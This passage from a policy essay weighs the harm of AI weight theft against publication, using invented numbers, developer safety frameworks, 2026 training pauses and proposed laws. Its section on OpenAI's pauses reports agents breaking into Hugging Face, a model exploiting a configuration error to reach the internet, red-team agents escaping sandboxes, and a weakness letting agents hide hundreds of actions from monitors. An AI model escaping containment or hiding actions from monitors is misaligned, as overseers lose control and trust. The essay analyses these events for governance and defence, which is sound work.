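Publishing an agent also gives it to the intelligence service, immediately and for free. If theft is worse than publication, it is only because other people don't have the agent, don't know about the theft, or haven't prepared for it.

If the developer publishes the agent, the foreign telephone company from the earlier example can use it on its half a million lines of code and perhaps repair the fault before the service gets in. If the agent is unpublished and only the service has stolen a copy, the company can't use it and has no particular reason to hurry. The developer may not know about the theft either, or may prefer not to mention it. Brundage observes that a hack the public never learns about can harm users and national security without directly harming the hacked company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises a related concern that thieves could obtain models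 used inside companies before defensive countermeasures have spread.

Just knowing what a model can do helps defenders. METR gives the example of image generators before their developers add safeguards. If people know that such a program can make a photorealistic picture of anything, they can trust pictures less. Likewise, the telephone company could make its repairs sooner if it knew that somebody had an agent good at break-ins.

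A stolen model may also have had less safety work than one meant for the public. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had its own specialists try to make it dangerous. A developer that never plans to publish its weights has less reason to do this or to filter the training data. Bengio and colleagues also note that closed models are more capable on average.

Defenders don't always gain from publication, though, because they can take months to install their repairs. A hospital with an overworked computer department could easily be worse off. Much of the comparison depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from a particular agent, which is an empirical question.

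### A model with invented numbers

Let *p* be the chance of theft and *T* the harm that the thief would then do. Let *R* be the harm that everybody would do with a published agent, and *B* the harm that defenders would prevent because they had it too. Training the agent and guarding it badly has an expected harm of *pT*, and publishing it has a harm of *R* − *B*. The two are equal when

p = (R − B) / T.

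Suppose that theft would cause 60 units of harm (*T*) and release would cause 100 (*R*), made up of the same 60 from the state and 40 from criminals and everyone else. If the chance of theft is 0.3, the expected harm from theft is 18, less than a fifth of the harm from release. If the chance is 0.9, the expected harm is 54. That is still well below 100, but if publication lets defenders prevent 50 units of the harm from release, only 50 remain, and theft has the higher expected harm.

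The same arithmetic, in which all the inputs are invented, applies to withholding agentic training. Suppose the thief's 60 units of harm build up evenly over a six-month lead, and withholding the training delays him by two of those months. Withholding then averts a third of the harm, whatever the chance of theft. The developer could instead train the agent and lend it early to defenders without giving them the weights, as Anthropic did with an earlier Mythos model. In the table, this lets defenders prevent half the harm a thief would do.

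| What the developer does | Expected harm if *p* = 0.3 | Expected harm if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the agent and keeps it to itself | 18 | 54 |
| Leaves out agentic training | 12 | 36 |
| Trains the agent and lends it early to defenders | 9 | 27 |
| Publishes, and defenders gain nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Publishes, and defenders prevent 50 | 50 | 50 |

The table includes only harm from the thief or from publication. It leaves out both misuse by the developer's own customers and the agent's benefits to honest ones.

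Whether training an agent can be as harmful as releasing it depends on the benefit to defenders, *B*. If *B* is zero and the thief would do less harm than the whole world would, training is less harmful than release even when theft is certain. If *B* is 50, the two are equally harmful at a chance of theft of about 0.83, and if it is 70, at 0.5. Nobody has measured *B* for an agent, and it probably differs between tasks. It should be fairly high for finding software faults, which owners can then repair, and low for exploiting weaknesses that defenders cannot repair, such as people's willingness to believe a convincing liar.

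How close *T* is to *R* also depends on how dangerous the thief is compared with everyone else. Someone who thinks one government poses nearly all the danger will put *T* close to *R*, while someone who worries mainly about ransomware gangs will put it much lower. The chance of theft matters too, but it cannot make the second claim true by itself.

The estimate that withholding prevents a third of the harm depends heavily on the assumption that harm builds up evenly. If the service needs only a week to plant its back doors, it can still do so in the four months it has left, and withholding may prevent very little. But withholding could entirely prevent one large attack that takes five months to prepare, because the service would have only four.

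In the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to make a similar calculation before building a model, combining its estimated dangerous capabilities with the probability of theft. Better security lowers the risk estimated this way, but if training a model amounted to releasing it, the estimate would equal the risk of release however good the security was.

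### The same premise used to argue for publishing

Someone who thinks theft is almost certain can conclude that the developer should publish the agent. In the table's right-hand column, publishing causes slightly less harm than secrecy when it greatly benefits defenders. If hostile governments will have the agent anyway, secrecy only withholds it from people who would use it to protect themselves.

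*Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backs open models, considers OpenAI a tempting target for Chinese espionage. In July 2026 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed a public letter supporting open-weight models, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (Axios, 2026) notes that the signatories probably expect open models to increase demand for what they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that open models could be dangerous. They also have a commercial interest, since open models threaten their sales.

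Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, gives a different reason for spreading models widely. In August 2026 he argued that the biggest risk from AI is one entity with too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and Meta published the weights of a new model. On that view, a powerful government with a secret AI agent is a particularly bad outcome. But a year earlier, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would need to be careful about which models it opened as they approached superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). He has also promised that an independent board will have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases. A developer that holds some models back still has to protect them from theft, which a board that reviews releases will not do.

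The developer can also lend the agent to defenders, which weakens the argument for publishing it. In the table, lending gives defenders half the benefit they need with half the expected harm of publishing, even when theft is very likely. Those numbers could easily be wrong, but more generally, defenders can use an agent that stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can choose which defenders to trust. Publishing makes sense mainly if the developer cannot find or reach the people who need protection, or if nobody trusts the developer to choose them.

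Brundage thinks developers can learn to protect the best weights, so he would reject the premise as well. He also wants some models to stay open, because their benefits are large. His position is hard to reconcile with treating every trained model as released, since developers would then have no reason to choose which models deserve expensive protection.

### Planning as if the weights were public

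The third claim is the easiest to defend, because a developer has to decide whether to train an agent before knowing whether anybody will steal it. A cautious engineer designs a bridge for a load it may never carry. Similarly, a developer could ask what would happen if anyone could download its next agent's weights, and not train the agent if the result would be unacceptable.

The institute's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gives related but less demanding advice. It says that a developer should build a model that "relies on confidentiality" to prevent misuse only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. If that risk grows, the developer should adjust or halt further work until the risk is under control. A developer can follow this advice either by making a model that would be safe to publish or by guarding one that would not be, whereas the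 third claim allows only the first option.

Because of that difference, a developer that follows the third claim can give up more good than the harm it averts. Suppose an agent would do 30 units of good for honest customers. In the table, publishing it does at least 50 units of harm, so the developer leaves out the agentic training. This gives up 30 units of good to avert 6 units of harm if the chance of theft is 0.3, or 18 if it is 0.9. The claim gives the wrong answer for any agent whose value is greater than the harm averted by leaving out the training but less than the harm of release.

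The three claims matter least for a model that is no better than what anyone can already download, because stealing or publishing it adds almost nothing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in tests before its release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open-weight models did about as well. The European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, exempts a developer from its model security commitment if a publicly available model is more capable than the developer's own.

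A developer would do better to treat publication as the bad case in its planning, and then estimate how likely a theft is, how far the copy would spread, and what withholding the agent would prevent. This takes more work than the third claim requires, and it lets a developer that wants to sell agents choose estimates that favor its plans. Nobody can adjust a simple rule just before a launch, but a rule that ignores the quality of a developer's security gives the developer no reason to improve it.

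### An agent used only inside the company

Suppose a developer has an agent a year ahead of all others and uses it only for its own research. Nobody outside the developer has studied the agent, and the telephone company does not know it exists. A state that secretly stole it would gain an unusual advantage, and publishing it would help defenders more than usual because they have nothing like it. The second claim is most plausible in this case, and theft could even be worse than release.

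Stix and colleagues say that outsiders cannot confidently judge the uses and risks of an internal AI system from public evidence. They recommend that developers tell selected government agencies what these systems can do, which tests they have passed and what safety measures they have. They also want developers and governments to prepare together for emergencies. The worst feature of a secret theft is that defenders do not know what kind of attack to expect, and these steps would help because somebody responsible for defence would know.

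Telling people about the agent may attract thieves. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security. A developer should therefore be careful about announcing the agent publicly, but it can privately warn the people who protect telephone networks. It can also set tight caps on outgoing data, because it isn't serving millions of customers. Such a developer is better able to prevent a theft than one that sells its agent widely, though it has more to lose if the agent is stolen.

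### An agent already on sale

Now suppose anyone with a credit card can use the agent, subject to identity checks, monitoring and approval of risky actions. The telephone company can already run it on its own code. Security researchers have tested it, rivals have probably begun to distil it, and an open-weight model may catch up within months.

Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders less than in the first case. If it lets them prevent 10 units of harm instead of 50, the net harm of release in the invented example is 90, and the expected harm from theft stays below that even if theft is certain. The state would still benefit from stealing this agent, because it could remove the refusals and work out of the developer's sight. But criminals would still have only an account that the developer could cancel. Calling the agent "released" because it is on sale confuses access to a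 service with possession of the weights, which customers probably don't have for most agents now on the market.

### An agent that nobody is allowed to use

Suppose the developer trains an agent, finds in testing that it is too dangerous, and decides not to deploy it to anyone. This is the strictest deployment restriction possible, but it does not protect the stored weights from theft. The developer bears that risk without getting any benefit from the agent, apart from whatever it hopes to learn or sell later.

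An agent that is not running is also the easiest to protect. Thousands of chips no longer have to read its weights, so the developer can encrypt them, move them to a machine with no network connection, and divide the decryption key among several people. The developer can also delete the weights. Under the European code, a developer's security duties end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

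The risk of theft depends on how long the developer keeps the weights. If the chance of theft is 6% a month, it rises to about 31% over six months. Deleting the weights after one month keeps it at 6%. Deletion doesn't help if a thief copied the weights during testing, so a developer should secure its servers before training begins. But if nobody has stolen the weights, deletion still prevents later theft, so training the agent did not amount to releasing it.

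The developer might sensibly keep the weights to study what made the agent dangerous, or to deploy it when better safeguards are available. An offline copy would serve both purposes, so neither is a good reason to leave the agent on a research server where hundreds of employees can reach it.

### What supervision still protects against

In the invented example, publication led to 100 units of harm, 60 caused by a state and 40 by everyone else. Selling a closed agent without restrictions might also lead to most of those 40 units. If identity checks, monitoring and refusals prevent nine-tenths of the 40, they prevent 36 units of harm, whether the chance of a secret theft is 0.3 or 0.9.

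These controls bind customers, but not a state that has copied the weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft similarly distinguishes *unauthorised access*, in which somebody obtains a model without permission, from *unauthorised use*, in which somebody misuses access that the developer gave them. Approval rules and monitoring mainly defend against unauthorised use.

Developers' safety policies generally treat protecting a model's weights and safeguarding its deployment as separate jobs. When a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, the policies prescribe both, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also thinks testing before deployment can prevent many harms from customers, including cybercrime and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. A company that dropped such measures because it expected a theft would give criminals a powerful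 agent that the thief had no intention of sharing.

Restrictions on customers would lose much of their value if the stolen copy spread. A gang that could download the agent would have no reason to open an account with the developer, whose monitors would catch mainly careless criminals and those who couldn't afford to rent a server. Supervision would still prevent accidents with the developer's own copies, such as a faulty repair to a live billing system.

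## Policies that tie agentic training to security

Supervision protects against careless agents and dishonest customers but not against thieves, so a developer worried about theft needs another policy. It can wait to train an agent until it can protect the weights, or train the agent now and tighten security as its models improve. It can also rely on its deployment limits because it thinks theft is unlikely or its lead over competitors is short, or publish the weights so that defenders have the same tools. Each of these policies has supporters, though few of those supporters are thinking mainly about theft.

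### Withholding until the weights are secure

Hardly anyone seems to argue for withholding only agentic training until security improves. People who want to hold training back usually have a reason other than security, or want to withhold much more than agentic training.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed without autonomy. It would explain the world and answer questions with honest probabilities but have no goals of its own. Their main concern was agents that deceive people or resist control. A thief could still put such a model in a harness and ask it, step by step, which command would most probably get him into a telephone company's network. It is unclear how well this would work over a long job. But because the model would retain its knowledge of what works, a very capable Scientist AI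 would need guarding too.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The plan depends on security, though theft is not his reason for it, because American developers would have no time to go slowly if China could copy their models.

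Anthropic has come closest in practice to tying training to security. In October 2026 it told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he said the main purposes were to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

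Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell from this figure how many of the flaws would have helped a thief reach the weights.

Delaying pretraining protects against theft better than delaying only the agentic training, because it leaves no new model to steal. A state that steals a model without agentic training can add that training in perhaps two to six months. But delaying pretraining also holds back every ability, not just autonomy, so honest customers have to wait for the whole model rather than only the agent.

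However, a model does not need much guarding in its first weeks of pretraining, because an unfinished model is worth little. Anthropic could in principle have started in November and finished its security work before the run ended. It may have had good reasons not to, since moving a huge training run to a new cluster halfway through would be awkward, and an intruder in the old cluster could learn how Anthropic trains its models.

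The delay does little to slow AI down. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The delay still works as a security measure if the new protections are ready before there is a finished model to steal. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

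### Raising security as models improve

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Like most leading developers, he would train more capable models as long as the safeguards keep up. A developer can write this condition into a policy by naming an ability, the safeguards that a model with that ability needs, and the work that must stop if the safeguards are missing.

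Such a policy can apply long before deployment. METR compared three developers' safety policies and found that they set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had one threshold for deployment and another for further training. The blogger thezvi welcomed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's highest threshold is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

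- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions involve autonomy as well as skill. A model that found the same flaws only when an expert chose each step would not meet the first condition. So although this is officially a hacking threshold, a model would probably cross it because of agentic training.

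OpenAI's rules for autonomy in general are vaguer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. A model reaches the middle tier if it roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself, and ties none of them to a level of weight security.

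Google DeepMind does specify security levels for particular capabilities. IFP notes that the company planned SL2 for models that substantially increase somebody's ability to cause mass casualties, which would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended higher levels for AI research, with SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI development and SL4 for one that could replace a whole team of AI researchers. Models that can do AI research warrant more protection than those with weapons expertise because a thief who can automate AI research could go on to build the other dangerous abilities. Of the developers' rules discussed here, this framework comes closest to tying the security of the weights to autonomy. Even SL4 is one level below what is needed against a state's top-priority operation.

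The framework is less definite about stopping. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a passage in which company councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan might include a halt, but the passage does not require one.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to continue if it had no significant lead over a competitor. When Anthropic postponed pretraining later that year, it was more cautious than the policy required of a company without such a lead.

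### Accepting the risk, or publishing

A developer can also train an agent, limit its use, and accept the risk of theft. This is reasonable if states have little interest in the agent, or if an equally good open-weight model is only a few months away. By the earlier estimate, withholding such an agent delays a capable state by one to three months at most.

OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra resembles this policy. OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover severe harm both from malicious users and from the model taking unauthorised actions. Its safeguards against malicious use are refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, none of which would restrain a thief running a stolen copy. OpenAI lists protection of the weights in other documents, so it evidently takes theft seriously, but its case for release does not estimate how likely theft is or how much harm would follow.

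Accepting the risk is most dangerous for a developer that underestimates its lead. By the time it discovers that its agent is a year ahead of other developers' agents, somebody may already have copied the weights.

Supporters of publication have no need to make training conditional on security, since they intend to release the weights anyway. A developer that prefers to keep the weights can still give defenders access to the agent. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

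### OpenAI's pauses

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the kind of training used to make agents. This is the best evidence so far of how a rule that applies during training works in practice.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI then paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

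Reporters differ on what OpenAI's rules required. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's conduct fits the second description better, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

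The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later update on Astra, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What stopped | For how long | What OpenAI did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Hardened its research environments, attacked them as a test, and extended its monitoring |
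| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Studied the model's behaviour in smaller runs and introduced new safety and security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days, until 1 October | Restricted internet access, had agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found |

The new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks, but a thief with a compressed copy and a fast connection might need only 17 minutes to send out the weights. Monitoring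 at this speed therefore protects the weights only in combination with a limit on outgoing data.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That would add about $21 million a year to the $105 million cost of running the 10,000 agents in the earlier example. OpenAI also mentions great cost and delays to its research but gives no figures. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost time may have hurt OpenAI more than the expense. A company that leads its nearest rival by three months would lose about 15% of that lead if it stopped all work for two weeks, though OpenAI stopped only part of its work.

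The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no way out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

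OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its agents. Its account of 18 August covers monitoring, alignment, and limits on what AI systems can reach, but not the theft of weights by outsiders. The announcement of 7 August lists stronger weight protection and encryption among the new controls but gives no further details.

Some of the measures would hinder a thief anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research clusters that are entirely cut off from the internet, so a thief who reached the weights there would need another way to get them out. But a sandbox restricts only the model, so it would not stop a bribed employee who has permission to copy the weights.

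For a few weeks, OpenAI held back agentic training while it improved security, which is roughly what someone who accepts the theft argument would recommend. But its base models and earlier agents could still be stolen, and its published reasons for resuming covered the risk of agents escaping but not the risk of spies breaking in.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would also be a good place to address theft. The developer could set out which attackers might steal the finished agent, how long they would need, and what they could do with it that they could not do already.

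### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it does not set a required level of security. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to halt training under certain conditions would be legally binding, but the law does not require them to make one. They must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the authorities might never learn of a quiet theft by an intelligence service. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. Neither law forbids developers from training agents they cannot protect.

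The European Union's code of practice comes closer to governing training. Developers who sign it agree to protect a model against theft throughout its life, and to continue developing it only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also specify which kinds of attacker their security should stop. The public summary of OpenAI's framework doesn't name any, though the full version may. Signing is voluntary, and the code leaves the first judgment about acceptable risk to the developer.

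An agent used only inside the company could still receive less attention. OpenAI applies its framework's risk assessments to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. A state would probably most want to steal an internal model that is far ahead of the rest, and the risk of theft exists even if the model never tries to evade oversight.

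Amodei wants a law that goes further, requiring companies to assess security risks each time they begin training or internally deploying a new leading model and allowing the government to block either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If regulators counted protecting the weights as part of security, such a law would be a legal form of training-time withholding.

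He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. But a thief would not obey this limit on use. A state that stole the model in the first week could be using it for AI research before its developer was allowed to, so the security of the weights matters more the longer the law makes developers wait.

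Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability level. OpenAI did not specify how to enforce this. It would base the levels on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would probably also miss much of what agentic training adds, since a model can become far better at long tasks without predicting text any better. A rule meant to cover agents would therefore have to rely on the other tests.

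### A government programme for SL5

All these rules depend on developers being able to buy or build good enough security, but no developer can yet defend against a state's best operations alone. IFP's proposed national programme would have the White House coordinate the agencies that have the missing skills. The NSA would help developers look for weaknesses in their software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove programs correct. The Commerce Department would trace where chips and other components come from. The cybersecurity agency CISA would help develop background checks for people with access to sensitive systems.

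Under the plan, teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and an insider's credentials. These tests may be the most useful part of the plan in the short run, because they need no new buildings and would replace some of the guesswork about premise 3 with results, even if the public never saw them.

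IFP argues that companies will not spend enough on security on their own because they bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door in an AI system for use in a war, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. IFP wants the country to have the option of SL5, and leaves for later whether to require it, pay for it or make it voluntary. The programme by itself would therefore put no condition on training, but it would make such a condition easier to meet.

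The government would own the most secure data centres and run them jointly with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories. This should help protect against foreign spies, but not against the developer's own government.

### A developer that holds back alone

A company that withholds agentic training or slows down to improve its security may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't. IFP makes this point about security spending, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei thinks the top American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay could use up 12% to 23% of that lead over Chinese developers. OpenAI complains that it had to pause without knowing whether other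 laboratories had comparable standards.

Amodei replies that good practice spreads. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such conversations the others become much more interested in the policy. This is his own account, and a company can copy a testing method much more easily than a six-week delay. Investors, at least, did not react badly to the delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

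A common rule would deal with the objection more directly, and both companies say they want one. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Pachocki has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across countries as well as companies, and Lifland thinks only an international agreement could provide enough time.

Withholding by a single developer also does nothing to stop a thief who can steal from an equally advanced rival. Better security has the same limitation, but it lets the company's customers keep the agent. A developer acting alone should therefore spend on security first. Withholding makes more sense for a developer with a large lead, and such a developer can also best tolerate the delay.

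### Whether better security would encourage racing

Better security might also make the race to build powerful AI more intense. Suppose a government expects to gain *V* from having a decisive AI system before its rival, and the rival has a chance *s* of stealing the system almost at once. Being first is then worth about

V × (1 − s).

If better security cuts *s* from 80% to 20%, both governments have more reason to hurry. Being first becomes four times as valuable, and coming second becomes worse because the loser is less likely to catch up by theft.

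The effect is plausible, but weak security also gives developers a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead and wants to spend six months of it on testing. If its weights are secure, it can do that and still be three months ahead. If a rival steals the model in the first month, the rival can use it untested for the next five, and the developer will be under pressure to cut the testing short. Companies also compete for customers and investors, and better security would not remove that pressure.

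Whether security speeds up the race or slows it down depends largely on whether leaders use a secure lead to be more cautious or to get further ahead. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes give up a few weeks, but they are little evidence about whether companies would give up months. Anthropic's policy suggests that security would make that company more likely to pause. Since version 3.0, the policy has left Anthropic free to continue development when it has no significant lead, so a theft that wiped out its lead would also remove much of its reason to pause.
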